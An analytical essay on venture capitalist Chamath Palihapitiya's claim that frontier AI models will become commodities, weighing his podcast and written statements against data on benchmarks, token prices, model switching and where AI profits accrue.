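# Chamath Palihapitiya's claim that frontier AI models will become commodities

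## What Palihapitiya has claimed since 2023

Chamath Palihapitiya is a venture capitalist and podcaster who has argued since 2023 that AI models will become commodities, meaning goods that buyers treat as interchangeable, so sellers compete on price. Fortune (2023) identified him as a former Facebook executive and the chief executive of Social Capital, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. He makes most of his forecasts on *All-In*, the podcast he hosts with Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg. Axios (2026) reported that his opinions are influential in the White House and among hundreds of thousands of listeners. If he is right, the companies that train models will struggle to profit from them, and the money will go to sellers of chips and computing, owners of rare data and makers of products built on the models.

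A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which developers can build many products. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at any given time, and frontier labs are the companies that train them, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic. Training is the expensive process that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the trained model to get answers, and each run costs money, mostly for chips and electricity. Labs price inference by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word. A lab's gross margin is the share of revenue left after it pays the direct costs of providing its service. Those costs usually exclude training new models.

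Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines. Customers can use a closed model only through its maker or the maker's partners. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, but Axios noted that they are not fully open source because Meta did not release all of the data, code and processes needed to reproduce them from scratch. Palihapitiya and his co-hosts usually call both open-weight and fully open-source models "open source."

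### The statements

Palihapitiya made a forerunner of the claim on 13 January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT launched. He predicted that Google would open-source its models to "scorch the earth", according to All-In Predictions' *E111* (2025), part of a site that collects the hosts' forecasts. He reasoned that Google's most important task was to protect its search business, and that the best way to do that was to make the models as free as possible. In the same episode, Sacks recalled a co-host saying that capabilities like OpenAI's would eventually become commodities, or at least that several companies would offer them.

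Palihapitiya made the argument more fully in March 2023, using the gold rush of 1849 as an analogy. According to TubeGraph's machine-made summary of the episode, the companies building large language models are the gold panners, and the chipmakers are the sellers of picks and shovels, with AMD and Nvidia as clear winners. Palihapitiya added a third group, the owners of "white truffles", meaning unique sources of data that markedly improve a model's output when its developer uses them in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to feedback on its answers. He gave Facebook and Quora as examples, though he thought a startup could gather enough data to join them. He complained that most AI investment was going into the "bologna in the middle" rather than into chips or unusual data.

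OpenAI had just cut the price of the ChatGPT model it sold to developers by 90%. Palihapitiya suggested that it might be trying to charge so little that nobody else could afford to compete, then grow very large on volume while keeping a tiny cut of each transaction, much as cloud computing had. He thought it might need Microsoft's money to cover losses along the way. This theory fits poorly with the gold-panner analogy, in which most model makers go home poor, because it has a model maker becoming enormous on tiny margins.

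Palihapitiya also took up the truffle theme in a remark of uncertain date, which All-In Predictions quotes. He said the hunt that mattered was the "hunt for proprietary data", meaning data that one company holds and its rivals cannot obtain, because one had to assume that all the models would "eventually just get commoditized".

In December 2023 he said more bluntly that foundation models would proliferate and that "the cost of those models will go to zero". All-In Predictions gives this prediction a horizon of several years, but the words it quotes include no timeframe. They also don't specify whether he meant the cost of training a model or the price customers pay to use one.

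Two months later Palihapitiya made the claim in its strongest form. He said foundation models "will have no economic value", in a passage that All-In Predictions places 42 minutes into a February 2024 episode. He said they would be a powerful part of the substrate, "broadly available and entirely free". In another passage from that month, quoted by All-In Predictions, he called the view a refinement of his guess from a year earlier. He said sellers of picks and shovels and owners of proprietary data could make a great deal of money, while open-source models would "crush the value of models to zero economically", even as their utility went "to infinity".

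Both passages fit the discussion of AI investing in the episode that All-In Predictions dates to 9 February 2024, and the context narrows their scope. Recall's *E165* (2024), a machine summary of the episode, limits the claim to closed models trained on open data, which would exclude a lab with data that nobody else could get. The summary also divides OpenAI into three businesses: a closed model trained on the open internet, the ChatGPT app, and services for large companies. "No economic value" refers only to the model, which could be worthless by itself even if the app were very valuable. Applying the phrase to the whole company would take further argument.

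On 17 May 2024, just after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, Palihapitiya said the industry was "probably within two years" of standardized building blocks. All-In Predictions records him saying that only then would "the real businesses get built", and that the Facebook of AI did not yet exist. In the same episode, Calacanis said models were becoming about 90% cheaper every year, or 99% over two years. All-In Predictions also records a milder remark by Palihapitiya from around the same time, that the models "will roughly all be the same" and all be very good. He said customers would pay for the "scaffolding" around them, by which he meant whatever else a developer needs to turn a model into an application.

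The longest exchange on the subject took place in the All-In episode *DOGE kills its first bill, Zuck vs OpenAI, Google's AI comeback*, which All-In Predictions dates to 20 December 2024. The guest was Aaron Levie, chief executive of Box, which stores and manages files for businesses. Palihapitiya started from a chart by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which showed that OpenAI's market share had fallen from half to about a third over the previous year, while Anthropic's had doubled. The chart reminded him of 2007, when he was at Facebook and MySpace looked like the winner.

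He gave three reasons why a leader's position might not last. First, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk could raise almost unlimited capital, so they would win any race to buy hardware. Second, model quality was approaching a ceiling, a view he attributed to the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, so developers were working on things around the model, such as memory and user experience. Third, customers switched freely, and he said his own software company, 8090, was "completely promiscuous" in its use of models. It had gone from relying on OpenAI to relying on three or four suppliers, and he wanted 30 or 40, with a router, a program that sends each task to a suitable model. He concluded that it was all "getting commoditized quite quickly" and wondered where the market value was.

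Models kept improving through 2025 and 2026, which weakens Palihapitiya's claim about a ceiling. 8090's switching between models is better evidence for commoditization, but it also counts against it. Palihapitiya explained that 8090 switched because the models offered different balances of cost and quality for different tasks. A buyer who needs a router to choose among 30 suppliers does not regard their products as identical. But the router makes it easy to leave a supplier, which puts pressure on prices even where the models differ.

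Levie agreed with much of this and explained the economics. He argued that research breakthroughs spread too fast for any lab to keep a secret for long. Labs then compete on computing power and perhaps data, which four or five companies can afford. With enough competition among them, the price of a token should fall to the cost of running the computers, plus perhaps 10 or 20%. This can happen even if open models don't win. As long as Meta offers one close to the frontier, any company can host it, which limits what the maker of a closed model can charge. Levie had seen the same thing happen to storage. Its price had fallen by a factor of hundreds since Box began, and Box now gave customers unlimited storage while earning a gross margin of 82%, because customers were paying for the software built on it.

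Palihapitiya restated the point for the others, saying that the price he or Levie paid the model makers "will effectively go to 0". Levie corrected him, saying it would go to the cost of the compute plus a little margin. He added that model makers as a group might still earn ten times their revenue at the time, because the market was barely in the first percent of its growth, and OpenAI's income was starting to resemble software subscriptions more than token sales.

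A few minutes after the correction, Palihapitiya again said that the cost of using a model "effectively goes to 0", along with the marginal costs of compute and energy. He also said he thought that sellers set prices by adding a reasonable margin to what a good cost to make, and that an unemotional buyer sees the price the same way. That describes a market with many equivalent sellers. A lab with the only model that can do a certain job can charge based on what the job is worth, so his pricing theory already assumes that models are interchangeable.

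Palihapitiya's language softened in 2026. In *Where Value Accrues in the AI Stack*, published on 1 May, Palihapitiya (2026) wrote that the price of running a model had dropped 1,500-fold in six years and that "intelligence is becoming free". That is a little more than a threefold fall each year, well short of the tenfold rate Calacanis had quoted. On the All-In podcast of 29 May, according to a machine transcript, Palihapitiya said the models at the top of the leaderboard "appear almost indistinguishable", naming GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

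Other statements from the year are hard to reconcile with the idea that models are worth nothing. In June he told Axios that Meta could have been one of three winning "pillars" of AI if it had embraced the role of America's open lab, and he put OpenAI and Anthropic on the winning side. If their models have no economic value, their success must come from making something else. The research list of Palihapitiya (2026) includes a September study of open and closed model makers and where the profits accrue, and a November one titled *Anthropic: Can It Keep Its Lead?* A company selling an interchangeable good can lead its competitors only by having lower costs.

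### Four meanings of "commodity"

Levie's correction separated two ideas that Palihapitiya had been treating as one, a price near cost and a price near zero. There are four such ideas in the record:

- **Cheaper ability:** a fixed level of ability costs less each year.
- **Interchangeable models:** buyers do not care whose model they use.
- **Thin margins:** makers earn little above the cost of running their models.
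- **No value:** models are worth nothing economically to the companies that make them.

None of these claims automatically leads to the next, though each can sound as if it does. Airline seats, for example, can get cheaper without becoming interchangeable. The fare from New York to London can fall for years, and travellers will still pay more for a direct morning flight than for a midnight one with a stop. Similarly, last year's AI model may cost a tenth of what it did while customers pay a premium for this year's best.

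Interchangeable goods, such as crude oil, can be very valuable to their producers. A refiner does not care who pumped a barrel of a given grade. If a barrel sells for $70, a producer that spends $20 to pump it earns $50, while one that spends $65 earns $5. A lab that could run an equally good model more cheaply than its rivals would be in the low-cost producer's position.

Thin margins do not make a model worthless either, but its maker must sell enough to recover the cost of training. If a model costs $1 billion to train and sells at 10% above the cost of inference, its maker must spend $10 billion on inference and take in $11 billion in revenue to recover the training cost. At 20%, the revenue needed falls to $6 billion. A maker with too few customers will not earn that much, particularly if a better model arrives first. The OpenAI that Palihapitiya imagined in March 2023, taking a minuscule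 cut of a huge volume, would recover its training costs.

In January 2023, Palihapitiya forecast that Google would give its models away to protect its search revenue. In that scenario, a free model is still valuable to the company that releases it. "No economic value" therefore has to mean, more narrowly than the phrase suggests, that nobody can make money by selling the model itself.

| Date | Statement | Meaning | Deadline |
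|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Google will give its models away to protect search | Zero price, but value to the maker | None |
| March 2023 | Model builders are gold panners; chips and rare data win | Interchangeable models and, by implication, thin margins | None |
| Uncertain | All models get commoditized; proprietary data matters | Interchangeable models | "Eventually" |
| December 2023 | The cost of models goes to zero | Cheaper ability | None |
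| February 2024 | Foundation models have no economic value | No value | None |
| 17 May 2024 | Building blocks become standardized | Interchangeable models | About May 2026 |
| Around May 2024 | Models are much alike; customers pay for scaffolding | Interchangeable models and thin margins | None |
| December 2024 | Models are commoditized; the price paid to makers goes to zero | Interchangeable models and no value; thin margins after Levie's correction | "Quite quickly" |
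| 1 May 2026 | Intelligence is becoming free | Cheaper ability | None |
| 29 May 2026 | Top models are almost indistinguishable | Interchangeable models | Describes the present |

Only Palihapitiya's forecast of 17 May 2024 has a deadline that can be checked, and it has passed. His remark about indistinguishable models came twelve days after that deadline and reads almost like a report that the forecast had come true. But he never said what would count as standardized, and similar leaderboard scores are weak evidence that customers would accept one model in place of another. His February 2024 claim has no deadline. Large revenues at OpenAI or Anthropic in any one year make it less plausible but cannot refute it, because he can always answer that the market has not matured yet.

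## Are AI models interchangeable and getting cheaper?

Palihapitiya's statements add up to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The leading models are converging in ability.
2. Open-weight models follow close behind them.
3. Buyers can switch models at little cost.
4. Therefore, prices will fall toward the cost of inference.

The conclusion needs all three premises. A lab whose model is far ahead can charge more for it. If the only close rivals are a few closed models, their makers may match one another's prices rather than undercut them. If switching is expensive, customers will stay with a supplier that charges more than its rivals.

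His remark that the top models "appear almost indistinguishable" is the first premise, and the 1,500-fold price fall he cites over six years is evidence for the conclusion. He made the full argument on CNBC on 14 July 2026. *Hidden AI overspending is about to hit earnings, investor says* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that he also warned in that interview that executives had lost track of what their companies were spending on tokens. Webull's *Chamath Palihapitiya Says Meta and Elon Musk Could End the '$50 Barrel* reports that he compared a million tokens to a barrel of oil, with a "barrel of intelligence" costing $56 from Anthropic and $26 from OpenAI, but $1.50 from Meta, $1 from Google or Elon Musk's xAI, and $0.50 from Chinese makers. He estimated that the cheaper models were "80 to 95% as good" and said that a price "rationalization has to happen".

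Webull also reported that Palihapitiya conceded that some complex tasks, such as cybersecurity, still need premium models. So his claim is about everyday business work, and he does not expect the first premise to hold for the hardest jobs.

### How close the models are

Benchmark scores support the first two premises. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. According to NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, which summarizes a Mozilla report, the open-weight Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI scored 57 on the index and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 61, the smallest gap yet recorded. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz writes in *Model release exhaustion* that the top score makes a large jump of three to five points about once a quarter. At that pace, a four-point gap is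 roughly two and a half to four months of progress.

More companies are also competing near the top. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder, its first model to join those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the frontier, according to *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026). Three days later Meta published the parameters of another model, Muse Spark Open, which can run on two Apple desktop computers.

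Kimi K3's score is 93% of Claude Opus 5's, within Palihapitiya's range of "80 to 95% as good". But a model with 93% of another's test score isn't necessarily 93% as useful. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82% of such jobs, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36%. The second model is 96% as reliable on each step but finishes less than half as many jobs. For a one-step job, such as summarizing an email, few buyers would notice the difference.

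Long jobs now make up much of the demand. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account, labels its customers' access keys by whether people or agents (programs that work through tasks on their own) seem to be using them. Keys labelled agentic accounted for 76% of its tokens in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). Cheap open-weight models process most of OpenRouter's tokens, so many developers evidently find them good enough for agents, even though such work might seem to favour the most reliable models.

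An average score also hides differences between kinds of work. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports on a survey of executives at 100 large companies by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI led in general chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. Google was strong almost everywhere except in coding. Buyers who thought the models were the same would have no reason to choose different ones for different work, although some of OpenAI's lead came from being first.

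### Whether buyers switch

The evidence on switching seems contradictory. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed companies in mid-2025. BigDATAwire reported that only 11% of teams had changed model supplier in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had done neither. Yet Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of the enterprise market had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 25%, and that Anthropic led with 32%.

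Both findings can be true because the market was growing so fast. Menlo's estimate of enterprise spending on models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. New customers and new projects can go to Anthropic without anyone cancelling a contract with OpenAI. Companies also keep several suppliers at once, so they can move work from one lab to another without "changing supplier". Wang and colleagues found that 81% were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier.

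Wang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that switching costs were rising. They pointed out that many OpenAI customers still used older models that they had adopted early and that "work well enough". This counts against easy switching, but it also partly supports Palihapitiya's claim, because a customer who is happy with an old model is not paying extra for the frontier. The survey also found that large companies were moving away from fine-tuning (training a model further on their own examples) and toward writing better prompts and routing tasks among models. A company can take its prompts to a new supplier more easily than a fine-tuned model, though it still has to retest them.

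Developers on OpenRouter switch models much faster. Tunguz found that the lead among open-weight models there passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi in late 2025 and early 2026, and then to a newer group that included Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Hy3. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that by late November, two DeepSeek models had held the top two places on the whole platform for five weeks. The third premise therefore describes new projects and small developers better than it describes a bank with a system already running.

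### Where prices have fallen

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen sharply, as Palihapitiya says. *Open vs. closed models*, by the asset manager Vontobel, reports that GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens when it launched in 2023 and that open-weight models of comparable ability now cost well under a dollar. Vontobel puts the fall at about a hundredfold in three years. That is between four- and fivefold a year, somewhat faster than Palihapitiya's own figure implies.

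Labs have also cut the prices of current models. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model in that family, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Willison (2026) noted that Luna's input price had been the same as that of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model, and was now a fifth of it. OpenAI also set the price of Terra, the next model up, at $2 for input and $12 for output (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*).

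OpenAI attributed part of its 80% price cut to its largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it said had rewritten some of the code that runs the models and helped cut the cost of serving them by 20%. That saving is too small to explain the whole price cut. The rest must have come from other savings or from OpenAI's margin, and a company gives up margin when it fears losing customers to cheaper rivals.

However, the prices of most closed models do not change as they would in a price war. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded the daily list prices of 421 paid models on OpenRouter from 22 August to 19 November 2026. Open-weight models accounted for 97% of the 732 price changes. Almost half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6% of the closed ones. Prices rose as well as fell, and four in ten changes returned a model to an earlier price.

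The reason is probably the number of sellers. Buyers of an open-weight model can choose among hosts selling the same model, which makes it a commodity in the strict sense, whereas only the maker of a closed model sets its list price.

If buyers were coming to see closed and open-weight models as interchangeable, the price gap between them should also be shrinking. *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found no measurable change in the gap since 2023. Closed models were listed at a median of 5.6 times the price of open-weight ones. But the estimate of the trend is so imprecise that it is compatible with the gap shrinking by about 23% a year or growing by 86% a year.

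Patience argues, much as Levie did in 2024, that open-weight models can hold down prices without winning market share. The executives surveyed by Wang and colleagues lent this some support, saying the full costs of using open and closed models were converging as labs and cloud companies cut their prices. Full cost includes staff and servers as well as tokens, so it can converge while list prices stay far apart.

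### Tokens, dollars and two kinds of buyer

Open-weight models process most of the tokens on the services that route developers' requests. In mid-2026, they produced 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that Tunguz could assign to open or closed models. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that their share reached 56% in August on a similar service run by the software company Vercel, where the average price of a token fell by 23.2%.

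Sellers can lose two-thirds of the volume in this market and still collect most of the spending, because prices differ so much. As a rough illustration, if closed models had 30.9% of the tokens and charged 5.6 times as much per token, they would collect about 71% of the money. The true share could be higher or lower, because 5.6 is a median of list prices and doesn't account for how much customers buy of each model.

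Total spending on tokens has also risen as prices have fallen, at least until recently. Between early January and mid-November 2026, paid token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold and spending grew 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The average price per token fell by 83%. Few closed models changed price in the autumn, so much of the later decline must have come from cheaper hosts, new models and buyers switching to cheaper models.

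By November, lower prices were bringing in little extra revenue. OpenRouter's published measure of how strongly use responds to price fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. At 1, a price cut leaves customers' total spending on OpenRouter unchanged, and below 1 it reduces that spending. Over the latest four weeks, token use rose by 39% but spending did not grow.

Surveys of large companies, by contrast, suggest a shift away from open-weight models. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI that year. Its data put the open-weight share of the enterprise market at 11%, down from 19%, according to Aigazine's *Enterprise AI market hits $37B as Meta's Llama slips*. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, the preference for closed models had grown steadily since March 2024. Executives cited the pace of improvement, a shortage of AI staff and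 data security as reasons. Still, only a little over a third of them preferred closed models.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the samples barely overlap:

- **Who is buying:** OpenRouter serves developers who want to compare models. The companies surveyed by Wang and colleagues all had revenue of at least $500 million, and the survey left out startups, which often use fine-tuned open-weight models.
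- **What counts:** OpenRouter's spending data leave out subscriptions and tokens bought directly from a lab. About 80% of the surveyed companies were comfortable with a lab hosting their models directly.
- **Which models:** Llama was the most popular open-weight model among companies in Menlo's data, and it had received no major update since April 2025. On OpenRouter, six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, as Yicai Global reported.
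- **When:** Menlo's figures are from 2025. Open-weight models handled only about a third of OpenRouter's tokens late that year, according to NeuronFeed.

Neither sample represents the whole market. Andreessen Horowitz did not choose its respondents at random, and it invests in OpenAI, just as Menlo invests in Anthropic. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service whose main attraction is easy switching, so they are the buyers most likely to behave as Palihapitiya predicts.

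### Is a token like a barrel of oil?

Webull's account does not include the method behind Palihapitiya's prices, which do not match the list prices at the time. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) charts output prices as of 17 July, three days after the interview.

| Seller | Palihapitiya's price per million tokens | List price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $56 | $50 (Claude Mythos 5) |
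| OpenAI | $26 | $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google | $1 | $12 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | $1 | $6 (Grok 4.5) |
| Meta | $1.50 | $4.25 (Muse Spark 1.1) |

Labs charge less for input than for output, so no mix of the two at Anthropic's list prices could average $56. OpenAI's $26 could be a mix that is mostly output. The low prices may be for smaller models than those in the chart, or for mixes with a lot of cheap input, but in either case he was not comparing equivalent prices. For output alone, Anthropic charged about eight times as much as xAI, not 56 times.

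A deeper problem is that a million tokens has no fixed yield. Crude oil varies too, but a refiner can measure its density and sulphur content and estimate how much petrol a barrel will yield. Models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and they use different numbers of tokens to do the same job. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had set a record on a test of coding agents while using 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this comparison, but whatever the exact figure, a model that needs half as many tokens for a job can cost twice as much per token and the bill will be the same.

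The cost of a task also depends on how often the model fails. PitchBook argues that the price per token "says almost nothing about what a task costs", because an agent may go through many rounds of work and still fail. In a hypothetical example, a cheap model costs $1 per million tokens, uses 3 million tokens per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time. An expensive one costs $50 per million, uses 0.8 million per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time. Someone checks each attempt and orders another if it fails.

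An attempt costs $3 with the cheap model and $40 with the expensive one. On average, the cheap model needs 1/0.6, or about 1.67, attempts per success, and the expensive one needs 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If checking costs *c* dollars per attempt, the cost per success is (3 + *c*)/0.6 for the cheap model and (40 + *c*)/0.95 for the expensive one.

| Cost of checking an attempt | Cheap model, per success | Expensive model, per success |
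|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5 | $42 |
| $20 | $38 | $63 |
| $60 | $105 | $105 |
| $100 | $172 | $147 |

If checking is free, a fiftyfold difference in token price becomes roughly an eightfold difference in cost. The two models break even when checking costs about $60, or half an hour of work by someone who costs $120 an hour. The cheap model therefore costs much less overall for jobs that a computer can check almost for free, for instance by running a program's tests, but it could cost more for a legal brief that a lawyer must read closely.

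The example assumes that a failed task has the same chance of success on the next try. But the cheap model may fail because the task is too hard for it, and retrying would then waste money. A buyer could instead send each failure to the expensive model. The break-even point stays at about $60 if the expensive model still succeeds on 95% of those harder tasks. The example also leaves out mistakes that the checker misses. If those are costly, the more reliable model becomes the better buy sooner.

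### When the lead keeps moving

According to Vontobel, the newest models command premium prices while last year's frontier models become commodities. A lab can therefore lose pricing power over one model after another and still earn a premium, as long as it always has a better one to sell. Prices fit this account. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in 2023, and Tunguz put the blended price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, combining input and output, at $20 in August 2026. Over that period, the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell a hundredfold, but the price of the best available model stayed in the same range.

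Wang and colleagues take this view furthest. They wrote that progress had not slowed and that an "emerging oligopoly", a small group of dominant sellers, was still ahead of its competitors, contrary to predictions that competition would close the gap. They also found that 75% of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its most advanced models at the time, and that far fewer used its older, cheaper ones. But their survey dates from January 2026, before open-weight models took over most of the volume on OpenRouter.

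Palihapitiya's strongest reply is that most work does not need the best model. Six models handled 80% of OpenRouter's volume in the week of 10 August, at a blended rate of $0.50 per million tokens, a fortieth of Fable 5's price. Tunguz rated the platform's top models at 77% of state-of-the-art quality. He also cited data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, in which Fable 5 made up only 6% of Anthropic's tokens a month after its launch. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya flags a payback problem for frontier AI labs* (2026) quotes an August post in which Palihapitiya drew the same lesson and argued that new models might take a long time to earn back their costs.

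But there is a large middle market between the frontier and the cheapest models, where customers pass over the best model and still pay several times the lowest price. The other 94% of those Anthropic tokens also came from Anthropic's closed models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, cost $25 per million output tokens in July, about four times as much as Grok 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive model in OpenAI's main range, accounted for about a quarter of OpenAI's tokens in the Ramp data.

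Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier limits how long a lab can charge a premium for any one advance. If these models catch up in two and a half to four months, customers who switch quickly will stop paying the premium about then. Large companies, which rarely change suppliers, may pay it for longer.

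## Where he expects the profits to go

Cheaper models raise profits only for businesses that competitors find hard to copy. Suppose a company sells a bookkeeping assistant for $100 a month and spends $40 of that on tokens. If the tokens fall to $10, the company keeps the extra $30 only if it has few rivals. If others can copy the product, they will cut their prices and the savings will go to customers. Palihapitiya has suggested three kinds of business that could keep the profits, which are those that build applications, those that hold unusual data, and those that supply the chips and services that run models.

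In *Where Value Accrues in the AI Stack*, published on 1 May 2026, Palihapitiya divides the AI industry into six layers. From the bottom up, they are infrastructure (power, cooling and critical minerals), chips, data, models, execution and applications. In each he looks for "fulcrum assets", single points on which everything above depends. His examples include ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print every advanced chip, and a mine in North Carolina that he says every silicon wafer relies on. He compares such positions to Rockefeller's 90% of oil refining in 1880 and Cisco's 85% of internet routing in 2000. Cisco is an awkward precedent for an investor, because its shares were overpriced in 2000 and lost more than 80% of their value over the next two years.

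A month later he gave a shorter list, which left out data. It appears in Social Capital's *Chamath's Notes & Insight* (2026), which covers an investor conference that All-In held on 1 and 2 June. In a box headed "Chamath's read", he placed "defensible profit dollars" in silicon, because chips are extremely difficult to make, and in "very specific, broad-based applications". "Specific" and "broad-based" seem to conflict, but he probably meant products that do one particular job for many customers.

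The rest of the notes mostly summarizes other people's views. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argued that models were becoming a utility and that profits lay in applications. The notes also list the investor Thomas Laffont as a source for the theme "Models commoditize, compute doesn't", but they record him as calling the claim that models are commodities "thoroughly disproven".

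### Applications

Palihapitiya's best-known argument that applications will capture the profits compares language models to refrigeration. He said the inventors of refrigeration made some money, but Coca-Cola made most of the money by using refrigeration to build an empire. The Coca-Cola of AI, he said, "has yet to be built". Sylvester (2026), in *The Refrigerator*, dates the remark to February 2023, a month before the gold-rush analogy, but does not name the interview.

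*The Coca-Cola's of AI*, a 2024 essay from TOP Venture, compared the analogy with Coca-Cola's actual history. In the early 1920s Coca-Cola earned most of its money from syrup for soda fountains. As refrigerators spread to 70% of American homes, the company expanded its bottling so people could keep Coke at home, and advertised so they would look for it in shops. By 2024 it was worth $270 billion, about 100 times as much as the refrigerator maker Electrolux.

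But Coca-Cola dates from 1886 and listed its shares in 1919, before most homes had a refrigerator. This history favours established companies that adapt quickly, so the essay argues, against Palihapitiya, that many of the companies that will play Coca-Cola's role in AI already exist. A refrigerator maker is also paid once per refrigerator, whereas a lab charges a fee every time an application uses its model. The comparison works only if that fee becomes small, which the commodity claim was supposed to establish.

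More recently he has favoured one kind of application, the harness, which is software that gives a model tools and memory. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, the harness sends the model the request and the relevant files. The model replies with an action, such as running a test. The harness checks that the model has permission, runs the test and returns the result, and this repeats until the job is done. The harness can also save notes for next time. Because the harness holds the tools, permissions and notes, a company can replace the model and keep the rest.

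*Chamath Palihapitiya Backs Palantir* (Scott, 2026) quotes an August post in which Palihapitiya predicted that within three years, "as model costs converge", companies would turn to independent harnesses and "control planes", software that governs which models a company uses and what those models may do. His examples were the data-software company Palantir, 8090's Software Factory and Nous' Hermes. Scott notes that Palantir's platform already supports models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and xAI, and that Microsoft, Amazon and Google are building their own multi-model platforms.

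Converging costs are an odd reason to buy a harness that works with any model, because such a harness saves the most money when models differ in price. If all models cost the same and did the same work, a customer would gain little from being able to switch, except protection against a supplier later raising its prices. Palihapitiya's other reason is stronger. He expected companies to "realize the importance of data/IP leakage", and a company may well prefer to send its confidential files through software that no lab controls.

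The labs now sell applications too. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the June conference that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, and Arora said that the coding agents Codex and Claude Code were competing directly for the profits of application makers. A lab has an advantage because it pays only the cost of inference, while an independent company pays the lab's price. If the lab that sells $40 of tokens to the bookkeeping company spends $15 to produce them, it could launch its own assistant at $50 and have $35 left after inference. The bookkeeping company would have $10 left if it matched that price.

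Palihapitiya can answer that the independent company will switch models. If an open-weight model does the bookkeeping for $10, the company keeps $40 at the new price, more than the lab does. Application companies are therefore safest from the labs where models are interchangeable. Where only a frontier model can do the job, as with some long programming tasks, the lab can squeeze its customers' profit margins while competing with them.

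His reported remarks on software raise a further difficulty, because a harness is also software. In October 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya says AI has made software IP "effectively worthless"* relayed a post by the prediction market Polymarket that attributed those two words to him. The post does not give his full statement, so he may have meant only code or all software intellectual property. Either way, if a competitor can have an AI rebuild a product in a few weeks, the code no longer protects the company that wrote it.

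The best reply is that code was never the main protection against competitors. 24/7 Wall St. points to distribution and proprietary data, and Coca-Cola similarly had its bottlers and brand. The essay *Is AI Really Eating the World?* makes the same argument about databases. It argues that Oracle won through its sales force, support contracts and the difficulty of switching, although it didn't have the best database engine. Microsoft then competed by bundling an acceptable database with Windows Server at a lower price.

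Independent companies are not the only ones that can have these protections. The same essay attributes ChatGPT's lead to its early start and its brand, so OpenAI could be both the refrigerator maker and Coca-Cola. Microsoft can bundle an AI product as easily as a database. Palihapitiya's rule in the June notes is that companies with regulatory moats are safe for a very long time, and that among the rest, those with few physical assets are easier to disrupt. Most application makers have few physical assets, so by his rule they are vulnerable unless regulation protects them.

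### Proprietary data

Palihapitiya explained the value of data with an analogy about chefs. Two great chefs get the same three ingredients, and a third chef gets one more, which gives that chef a chance to make something special. The newsletter AI with Alec dates the remark to July 2023 in *AIWA "The One Thing" #24*. The shared ingredients stand for the public text on which every lab trains its models, and the extra one stands for proprietary data. The data's owner can train a model on it or give it to the model when a user asks a question, and a rival with an equally good model still cannot produce the same answer.

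In March 2024 he added that entrepreneurs with unique data would be able to license it to model makers for an "incremental revenue stream". Reddit was already doing so. In the filings for its stock market listing that year, it disclosed data-licensing contracts worth about $203 million in total, and it expected at least $66.4 million of that to count as revenue in 2024. That income was incremental, equal to about 8% of Reddit's 2023 revenue of $804 million. Reddit still made most of its money from advertising.

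The chef analogy fits the deals less well. Reddit licensed its posts to Google and later to OpenAI, so both got the extra ingredient and neither gained an advantage over the other. An exclusive licence would give one lab an edge, but that lab would have to pay more than all the other bidders combined. The owner of rare data can profit by selling it widely or by keeping it for a better product of its own, but each undermines the other. Reddit's fees are evidence that data has a market price, but they don't measure how much the data improved anyone's model.

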